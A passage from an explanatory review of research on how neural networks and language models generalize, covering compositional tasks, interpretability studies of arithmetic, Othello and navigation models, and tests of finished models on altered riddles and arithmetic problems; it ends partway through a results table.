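| A B 3 | rice | yes |
| C D 3 | rice | no |
| E F 3 | nuts | no, and E F never appears |

A B and C D share two contexts in the training data and give the same item in each. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts and give the same result in all of them, so A B and C D are functionally 2-equivalent. A learner that treats them as interchangeable can use the known result for A B 3 to predict rice for C D 3. The k-coverage of a training set consists of its own examples and every input that a learner can reach from them by a chain of such substitutions. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalization within this coverage.

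The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the answer from the most similar training example, would not produce this result. The training examples that share the most buttons with C D 3 are C D 1 and C D 2, so the rule would give tea or soup.

The account predicts that a pattern matcher can succeed on C D 3 but not reliably on E F 3, because nothing in the data shows which shelf E F selects. A model might still get inputs like E F 3 right in other ways. If the order of the first two buttons never mattered, a model that had learned this could work out the shelf for E F from the shelf for F E. If both steps followed the same rule, a model could apply what it had learned at one step to the other. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues filled in the tables for f₁ and f₂ at random.

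They then trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on a version with 50 symbols. The main training set had 10,000 examples, roughly a sixth of the combinations that the known parts allow. On inputs with a part that never appeared in training, accuracy stayed at chance (1 in 50) however long they trained the networks. No learner could have done better, because the tables are random, like the universe in the no-free-lunch theorem, and examples of some parts give no information about a part that is missing from training.

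Within the coverage, the networks did generalize, but they needed more evidence than the minimum. As few as 5,000 examples brought every new combination of known parts inside the coverage at k = 1. Yet networks trained on 10,000 examples learned combinations with many shared contexts much faster than combinations with few, some of which lagged even after very long training. A single shared context can also be a coincidence, since two different shelves have a 1 in 50 chance of holding the same item in a given position, but only a 1 in 125,000 chance of matching in three. Chang and colleagues suggest that this need for more evidence helps explain why models do badly on rare combinations that are technically in-distribution.

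They also proved how the amount of data needed for perfect results on new combinations grows with the number of symbols. The growth they measured agreed with the theory and stayed about the same when they increased the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

The task becomes harder if one symbol affects the output in two ways. If the second button helps select the shelf and also directly affects which item drops, the pairs A B and C D may give different items even when they select the same shelf, so the learner can't treat them as interchangeable. Networks trained on such tasks didn't form a single internal representation of the intermediate result. Training them to write out the intermediate step reduced the data they needed, but didn't solve the problem unless they had seen nearly every combination.

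These networks contradict the limit claim if "resemble" means sharing most of the same symbols, because they got inputs like C D 3 right. If "resemble" means lying within the coverage, the claim holds, but only because the experimenters had removed every other way to get the answer.

### Shortest paths on new maps and over longer distances

There is more to learn from shortest routes on a map than from a random table, because any stretch of a shortest route is itself the shortest route between its two ends. A solver can therefore build long routes out of short ones. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) used this problem in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* to separate two kinds of generalization that a single accuracy score would combine.

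In tests, models did well on maps that were not in their training data. A model that had only memorized routes couldn't do this, so the models must have learned something about finding routes that applies to other maps.

The models consistently failed on routes longer than those in training. Tong and colleagues attribute this to "recursive instability", a breakdown that occurs when a model has to keep extending its own partial solution. Some decline with length is normal even for a solver that has learned the right method. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, a 10-step route is right 90 percent of the time and a 100-step route 37 percent of the time. Xu's networks handled larger graphs, but they had the key operation built in, while a language model has to learn it from examples.

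The researchers also separated the effects of the training data, the training method and the computation used for each answer. The range of situations in the training data limited what the models could do. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely, made training more stable but didn't raise that limit. Extra computation when answering improved the results, but the models still failed on the longer routes.

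### Countdown puzzles with half the patterns removed

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found more transfer. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2 with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

Replacing the numbers with letters turns a solution into a pattern, such as A × B × C + D. After merging patterns that describe the same calculation, the researchers counted 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four. They could then leave chosen patterns out of training and see whether a model used them anyway. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning, giving a small reward for a correctly formatted answer and a much larger one for a correct answer.

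In one experiment, models were trained on a random half of the patterns. On four-number puzzles covering all the patterns, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 68 percent accuracy, compared with 82 percent after training on the full set. It never produced 4 percent of the patterns and always misapplied another 4 percent. Even if all of these were in the half left out of training, the model used about 84 percent of that half correctly at least once. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives 94 percent.

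Although these patterns were new to the reinforcement learning stage, Qwen2.5 may have seen them earlier, because it had already trained on a huge amount of text that presumably included a lot of arithmetic. To find out how much the model could already do, Park and colleagues ran another experiment in which they excluded the pattern A/B + C, and 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it, from reinforcement learning. They sampled 1,024 answers to each test puzzle before and after this training. The model used A/B + C correctly in about 1 percent of its answers to the ten puzzles built on that pattern before training, and in 55 percent afterwards. The share rose from 0.2 to 70 percent for A/B + C/D, but only from 0 to 0.2 percent for (A/B + C)/D.

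So practice with some solution patterns made the model much better at recognizing when to use others. This is evidence that it can use patterns it hasn't practised, though the experiment can't show that it invented a pattern absent from all its training data.

Some patterns were hard even when the model had practised them. In A/(B − C/D), the model has to write the division sign before the long expression. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 61 percent of the time when it used patterns with this shape, compared with 88 percent for patterns that divide one pair of numbers by another. Park and colleagues suspected that the model had trouble planning ahead. To test this, they had a model write every operation before both of its inputs, so that all patterns required planning. The gap between patterns with the long part on the right and those with it on the left mostly disappeared.

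### Sudden changes during pre-training

All these experiments rest on the assumption that a trained model generalizes in one way. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They used OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of language models whose developers have released all the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. The researchers wrote six tests in which a surface pattern leads to one answer and a more general ability leads to another.

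| Test | Example | Surface pattern | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | The prompt labels good film reviews negative and bad ones positive, then gives a new good review | positive | negative |
| Repeated answers | Several algebra problems have the answer 83, then 89 = 73 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | The answers to the first sums are 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
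| Plausibility | After obviously true and false claims, the claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year | false | true |
| Intuition | A bat and ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more, so what does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Persona | About 90 facts fit one historical figure, then a question about that person's doctor | no connection between the facts | the doctor's name |

OLMo3-32B scored 81 percent on the successive-answers test after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), 0 percent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Similar jumps occurred on the other tests and continued late into training. The training data was in random order throughout, so a planned change of material can't explain these jumps.

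Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations for the jumps. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable, which makes general measurement noise a less likely cause. The jumps also appeared when they measured the probability the model gave each answer instead of counting right answers. One more training step barely changed these probabilities, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the jumps but didn't remove them. They suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited space in the network, and that recent training data affects which prevails. In a small follow-up, they continued training one checkpoint on selected data and could steer it steadily towards either kind of answer.

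Larger models gave the general answer more often. On a letter-counting version of the repeated-answers test, OLMo3-7B stayed near 0 percent throughout training, while OLMo3-32B often answered correctly but could suddenly stop doing so. A checkpoint's behaviour on one dataset also poorly predicted its behaviour on another. In the flipped-labels test, the correlation between checkpoints' behaviour on two sets of film reviews was only 0.43.

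These tests put two kinds of answer in conflict to tell them apart, and they don't depend on the items being absent from the training data. The bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, is famous, although the researchers varied the items and prices. The flipped-labels test is open to dispute, because a model that calls a good review positive is giving the true answer. But the choice of checkpoint also mattered in more ordinary use. The researchers picked one checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and another at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same further training in mathematics, the earlier one scored 36.3 percent on graduate-level science questions and the later one 29.8 percent.

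### Why only some of the experiments found transfer

The variety of the training data explains much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues trained their models on at most three pairs of operations, while the Countdown models trained on dozens of patterns even when half were missing. Training does not reward a model for reading something that never varies, such as the marker after an initial F1. More varied training data helped in both studies. The DataAlchemy models coped better with new string lengths when the researchers presented the training text in segments of varying length. In Countdown, all three training runs succeeded with half the patterns, but only one of three did with 30 percent. In the failed runs, the model learned only to format its answers correctly, which earned a small reward.

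Broad pre-training is not enough by itself. Like the Countdown models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B were broadly pre-trained, but they failed on DataAlchemy after narrow fine-tuning.

The training method may matter too. After reinforcement learning on puzzles with three and four numbers, the 1.5-billion-parameter Countdown model solved 68 percent of five-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts. A version trained instead on correct answers without intermediate steps solved 33 percent. This is compatible with Tong and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning didn't raise the limit set by the data, because the Countdown model could already produce the arithmetic patterns and mainly had to learn when to use them. The comparison is uneven, since the second model had no useful worked solutions to learn from.

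Longer problems were difficult in all three studies that tried them. Even in Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 82 percent with four numbers to 36 percent with five and 10 percent with six. Its success on five numbers contradicts the strict limit claim if a puzzle must have the same number of inputs as the training puzzles to resemble them. But the decline fits the weaker claim that reliability falls as inputs become less like the training data. Part of the decline occurs because longer puzzles are harder, since the number of possible expressions grows quickly with each added number.

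A test's result can also depend on when in training it is run. If Wen and colleagues had tested OLMo3-32B only at 2.19 trillion tokens, they would have seen it always continue the number sequence instead of doing the subtraction. A test 20 billion tokens earlier or later would have suggested the opposite.

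## What networks compute internally

Two programs can give the same answers but compute them in different ways. Suppose one program adds numbers below 100 digit by digit, carrying where necessary, and another looks up each sum in a stored table. We can't distinguish them by their answers, but we can by damaging them. Deleting one table entry makes only one sum wrong, while breaking the carrying step makes every sum that needs a carry wrong. Researchers similarly disable parts of a trained network and see which answers go wrong to find out whether it has learned a general procedure or a collection of special-case rules.

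### How researchers inspect a network

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. For each input, every neuron outputs a number, called its activation, which later layers use. Researchers who have a copy of the network can record and change these numbers.

To find out what information the activations contain, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that takes the activations as its input. For example, a probe could be trained to detect from the X-ray classifier's activations whether a film carries the hospital's stamp. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the classifier uses it. A complicated probe may also compute the answer itself from information that any network would pass along, so researchers often train the same probe on a network with random parameters for comparison.

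Researchers find out what a network uses by changing its activations. They can set some activations to zero or to their average (ablation), or replace them with activations from another input (patching). If erasing the information about a stamp on an image changes a classifier's diagnosis, the classifier was relying on the stamp. Any large change can disrupt a network, so a good study also makes random changes of the same size and checks that they have less effect.

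### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used these methods on a small transformer that had learned modular addition. The task works like a clock with 113 hours, on which 0 follows 112, so 70 + 60 gives 17. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 70 comes after 69. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

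The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

By then the network was placing each number on several circles. On circle k, the number n lies k × n/113 full turns from the start. The network mainly used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On circle 14, 70 lies at 242.1 degrees and 60 at 156.1 degrees. The two angles add up to 398.2 degrees, or 38.2 degrees past a full turn, which is where 17 lies.

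The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles and combines them with a school identity:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For 70 and 60 on circle 14, this gives (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 17, is at an angle of zero and scores 1. But 25 is only 3 degrees away on circle 14 and scores 0.998, so one circle isn't enough to separate them clearly. On circle 35, 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores about 1.4.

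Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network works this way. A sum of five such cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in its output scores. The errors got much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, and the loss fell by 70 percent when they kept only those five. When they erased the ten directions in the activations that correspond to the five sines and five cosines, the network did worse than a uniform guess.

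They also tracked how the method developed during training. The network memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the circular method gradually formed while the test score stayed low. The score jumped only when a training penalty on large parameters made the network lose its memorized answers. The networks never generalized without this penalty or something similar. A network can therefore score badly on the test even when a general procedure is already largely in place.

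This network is a counterexample to one version of the limit claim, that networks only copy answers from similar training examples. Copying the answer from a training pair that shares one of the two numbers would always be wrong, because changing the other number changes the sum. But every number in the test also appeared in training, and the network would have no place on its circles for a 114th symbol.

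Later research found the same method in some other networks, but not all. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the delayed generalization and the trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition.

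### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do it. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in activations from other arithmetic prompts to see which parts of the network affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers, 1.5 percent of the total, were enough for most of its arithmetic performance.

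Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose that a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 has the right remainder, so the three rules together pick out the answer even though none of them does the subtraction alone.

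Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the important neurons to rules of this general kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent. The other rules still supported the right answer. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules fitted the sum brought accuracy close to zero. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorization. When Llama3-8B made mistakes, plenty of rules still matched the sum, but they gave the right answer slightly less support than when it answered correctly.

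A few months later, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) described a much more orderly method in three language models. The models represent each number as a point on a helix, a curve that circles as it rises. Middle layers combine the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum, and later layers use it to produce the answer. This closely resembles the rotation method in the small network.

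The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 follows a special-case rule, but it also marks one of ten positions on a circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic features to add numbers, but argue that these features are only part of a larger mechanism. Whether we see a procedure or a bag of rules depends partly on whether we study whole layers or single neurons.

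There is also evidence that a model can use its method for addition on other tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama handles concepts that repeat in a cycle, such as months. The researchers trained probes only on ordinary addition, then used them to change the numbers represented inside the model during the cyclic tasks, and the model's answers changed to match. Whatever the length of the cycle, the circles they found had periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit base-10 arithmetic. Rules tied to sums in the training text would not obviously transfer like this.

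Similar representations don't guarantee a similar method. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that language models with similar-looking representations of numbers can differ in what they can compute from them. In models trained on addition from scratch, the result depended largely on how numbers were split into tokens. If an answer takes several tokens, the model has to solve a modular arithmetic problem for each one, and it learns circular representations. If every number is a single token, several strategies work, and which one the model learns depends on the details of training. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that treat multi-digit numbers as one token, and warned that models that read single digits might work differently.

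All this concerns answers that a model produces immediately. A current chatbot can also write out the steps or run a program, so its accuracy on long sums depends on more than these internal mechanisms.

### Othello-GPT

A network may also need to keep track of a situation that its input never shows directly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Emergent World Representations* with Othello, a board game in which a player traps a line of the opponent's discs and flips them to the other colour. They trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played and did not include the board, the disc colours or the rules.

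The trained model's favoured next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained one. To test whether the trained model had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that began on C5, one of the four possible openings. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the new copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe, a small neural network, was wrong on 1.7 percent of squares, against about 25 percent when they used an untrained model. Simpler, linear probes were wrong on at least 20 percent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to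 the opponent, so its code for a black disc changes with every move. Linear probes could read the board once the researchers trained them to label discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether the probes only detect which squares have been played by comparing them with predictors that use the moves but don't compute the flips. The results still supported the idea that the network represents the board, most strongly in the "mine" and "yours" form.

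Li and colleagues also showed that the model uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. They changed the activations so that they represented one disc as the other colour, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, while a model that ignored the change would have made 2.68. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the average was 0.06. So the model can predict legal moves from represented positions that can't have occurred in training.

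### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can follow the rules of its world almost perfectly without representing much of that world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time.

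The main test used the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Researchers trained transformers on sequences that gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from random walks. For new pairs of start and destination, 96 to 99 percent of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 percent of the time.

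The researchers then introduced detours, replacing some of a model's chosen turns with random legal ones. A route to the destination always remained. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
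| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Two routes that reach the same corner with the same destination should allow the same onward turns. Vafa and colleagues checked this too, and even the random-walk model failed in half the cases. When they drew the map implied by that model's routes, it contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate gave a much better map. They concluded that the models had not recovered the street map.

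In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) overturned that conclusion for the random-walk model. They found a faithful map inside the model and could identify 99.6 percent of the intersections from its activations with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also edited the activations to move the taxi, in effect, to another corner next to its destination. In 93 percent of 200 test cases, the model then chose the correct turn from the new corner. Inserting a random corner instead worked 8 percent of the time.

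The model went wrong because it lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, and when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can become dominant. This happened mainly in conditions that training almost never covered. Training rides began 9 moves from the destination, while test rides typically began 32 moves away. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 from the goal made up 0.1 percent of ordinary rides but 5.4 percent of the test. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

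For the models trained on shortest routes, the same decoding method worked reliably for only 13 to 17 percent of intersections, which fits their sharp drop in performance on detours. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where a model trained on random games handled forced moves but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert games and shortest routes leave out most possible games and routes, so a model can predict them well without learning the whole board or map.

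### Orbits without Newton's law

A network may predict well without having learned anything it can use for a related question. The standard historical example is planetary motion. Kepler described the shape of the orbits, but Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force on a planet and applies to problems other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether what a transformer learns is more like Kepler's description or Newton's law.

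Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, but its force predictions were poor.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. From five samples of the model's predictions, the program produced five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The program found the correct law every time when it used predictions from a comparison model that had received the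 true masses, positions and velocities.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the trajectories contain little information about that part of the formula. A formula search can also return almost anything when the predictions are bad, so five strange formulas don't show that the model contains five laws. The result does show that the model could predict orbits almost perfectly without having a usable notion of force. This is compatible with the theorem linking robustness to causal models, because predicting more orbits of the same kind requires much less than coping with every intervention.

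The failure isn't built into transformers either. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that they can learn the Newtonian model after some general changes that don't include the law itself, such as giving nearby positions similar representations. The length of the history available to the model also mattered. With a long history, a model can fit the whole ellipse, as Kepler did, but with only the last few positions it has to compute how the motion changes from one moment to the next.

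Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello models on new questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs. The models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues saw a related tendency in the taxi model, which had similar representations for corners with the same legal turns. In this case the tendency was partly helpful, because if the model confused two such corners, its next turn was usually still legal.

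### How far procedures and partial rules reach

A network's success on unfamiliar inputs does not depend only on whether it has learned a general procedure or partial rules. The taxi model shows that a network can have an accurate map and still get lost. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a similar problem in long addition, where research traced errors in sums of ten-digit numbers to the signal for carrying. Noise sometimes pushes this signal over the boundary between two digits, so the answer is off by one. The procedure is right in principle, but each extra digit adds another chance of error.

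Partial rules can cover a very wide range of positions. Nikankin and colleagues point out that other researchers found Othello-GPT chooses its moves with many separate heuristics. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model first updates its internal model of the board and then uses it to predict the legal moves. So a board model and a collection of rules can exist in the same network. If each rule concerns only a few squares, a new position is mostly a new combination of familiar parts, which would explain how a model trained on 20 million games can handle a game with far too many possible sequences to memorize. In the test for *How High Is 0.6?*, Othello-GPT predicted a legal move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions.

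Errors this rare can still be harmful. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that probes on Othello-GPT can separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs and moving out of turn. Such probes might catch some mistakes before they matter. But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) shows that an opponent can easily provoke them. The researchers had 24 models trained on board-game records play against five programs designed to lead them into illegal moves, starting from openings in the models' training data. For most of the models, at least one program succeeded nearly every time.

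## Tests of finished language models on altered and new problems

Anyone who can send questions to a finished language model can test it, even without access to its training data or internal activations. Testers mostly use one of two designs. Some change familiar problems in ways that shouldn't make them harder. If a model does much worse on the altered problems than on the originals, part of its success on the originals probably came from familiarity. Other testers write problems that they believe nobody has published. If a model solves a problem that really is new, it can't have copied the answer.

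### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, tested models on a short family puzzle that most adults would find easy. In one version, "Alice has 4 brothers and she also has 1 sister", and the model has to say how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is 2, because Alice is his sister too. Another version swaps "brother" and "sister", so Alice has 4 sisters and 1 brother, and the answer is 5. In 60 trials of each version, GPT-4 was right almost every time on the first and almost never on the second.

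*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) reports results for many more models. On average across four versions of the puzzle, GPT-4o was right 59 percent of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51 percent and GPT-4 48 percent. Most of the others scored below 40 percent, and several never gave a right answer.

The researchers also asked control questions about the same family. One was how many girls there are in total, which needs the same addition as the original question and has the same answer. Models that had failed almost completely on the original got nearly all the control questions right, so they could read the sentences, recognize Alice as a girl and do the sum. The controls are somewhat easier, because the model doesn't have to count Alice among her brother's sisters. But this extra step can't explain GPT-4's results,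 since both versions of the problem it was given require it. The models were also unreliable at this step. Nezhurina and colleagues found that average scores rose when they added "Alice is female", although "she" had already made that clear.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did better, but not consistently. The table compares their scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, with their scores on a version of the puzzle that has friends instead of siblings.

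| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 41.7% | 15.0% |

The second and third models are both built on Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain why one fails and the other mostly succeeds. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70 percent on the friends puzzle and two harder ones, with only small differences between versions. The paper appeared in January 2026, but these models date from 2025 or earlier.

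### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) tested both newer models and people. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the plain answer became the right one. For example, the answer to "Feed me I live, give me water I die. What am I?" is fire. The altered version replaces "die" with "thrive", so the answer becomes a plant or any other living thing.

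Each model answered every item ten times. The researchers accepted any answer that made logical sense, even if it wasn't the one they had in mind. To measure how well a model remembered the originals, they also gave it the first 40 percent of each riddle and asked it to continue word for word.

| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals continued almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
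| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| 100 adults | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

About 91 percent of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. Models were more likely to make this error when they remembered the original riddle better. If a model had a 50 percent chance of solving a riddle, remembering the original better by one standard deviation was associated with a drop to about 43 percent for an altered riddle and a rise to 59 percent for an original one. The DataAlchemy models made a similar mistake when they followed the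 most familiar path from training.

But memory alone doesn't cause the failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86 percent of the altered ones, more than the human participants did. It looked for a trick in only about 3 percent of its answers to altered riddles, compared with 78 percent for Opus.

The study probably understates how well the models perform in ordinary use. None ran with a thinking mode, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Working through a problem before answering first gave language models real success on the ARC puzzles, so it might help here too. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which tested thinking models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, shows that it doesn't remove every such failure.

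The human results also need careful interpretation. Fascendini and colleagues left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had probably seen most of the originals. So the humans' low score on the originals mainly shows that the riddles are hard for people who don't know them. On the altered riddles, people gave a wrong answer about one time in five, but some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. One altered item asks when the end of Christmas is and accepts only December 25, although many Christians celebrate until early January.

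People can lose accuracy on altered problems in other tasks too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested people and GPT models on letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?", then repeated the test with the alphabet shuffled or replaced with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the GPT models got worse. When the puzzles needed one further step of generalization, people's accuracy also dropped substantially with symbols. On the hardest puzzles, both groups did badly with every alphabet. A model's drop on altered items is therefore strong evidence of a weakness specific to models only if people do not have a similar drop on the same items.

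### Irrelevant details in school arithmetic

The best-known test with altered problems is GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers published in October 2024. They changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, and in one version they added a remark that was supposed to have no effect on the answer. With the remark added, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9 to 63.0 percent, and other models lost even more. The researchers concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning, and people still cite the paper as proof of this.

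*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with added remarks, so the researchers had Opus write new remarks for 945 problems. They found almost the same drop as Apple had. They then asked GPT-5.5 which remarks a sensible reader might take into account. One remark said that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change his total. Only 117 problems had clearly irrelevant remarks, such as one about a discount on orders much larger than the order in question. On those, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, and no drop was distinguishable from zero. This was also true of the GPT-4o version that was current when Apple published its paper.

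The new remarks may have been easier to dismiss than Apple's, and using a language model to choose them is somewhat circular, because the auditor will tend to keep remarks that language models recognize as irrelevant. But when Opus did the audit instead, it kept about three times as many problems, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from models treating an odd detail as a hint.

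Rewording a problem can still cause errors, especially in smaller models. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) tested 34 models on reworded mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 9 to 11 percent for the smaller models and stayed comparatively stable for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Languages drawn at random

An altered problem always has a familiar original that can mislead the model. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, avoided this by drawing problems at random. Each problem comes from a tiny machine with three internal states. It reads the letters a, b and c, moves from state to state, and outputs 0 or 1 after each letter. The model sees the letters and outputs but not the machine. Suppose the machine outputs 1 whenever the number of a's so far is even. The model might then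 see this string and have to supply the next digit:

a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a

The last letter is the sixth a, so the answer is 1. A much simpler program, called an n-gram rule, can find this answer without counting. It looks for where the last few symbols occurred earlier and copies what came next. The string ends in 1a0a, which occurred once before and was followed by 1.

In a second task, the model received 30 strings that a machine accepts and had to complete a new one so that the machine would accept it too. The table compares GPT-5's results on both tasks with those of the n-gram rule and of a search through every possible three-state machine.

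| Method | Next output | Completing a string |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 96.4% | 100% |
| 6-gram rule | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5, machine not described | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5, machine described in technical terms | 96.7% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5, machine described as a house with coloured rooms | 96.6% | 87.5% |

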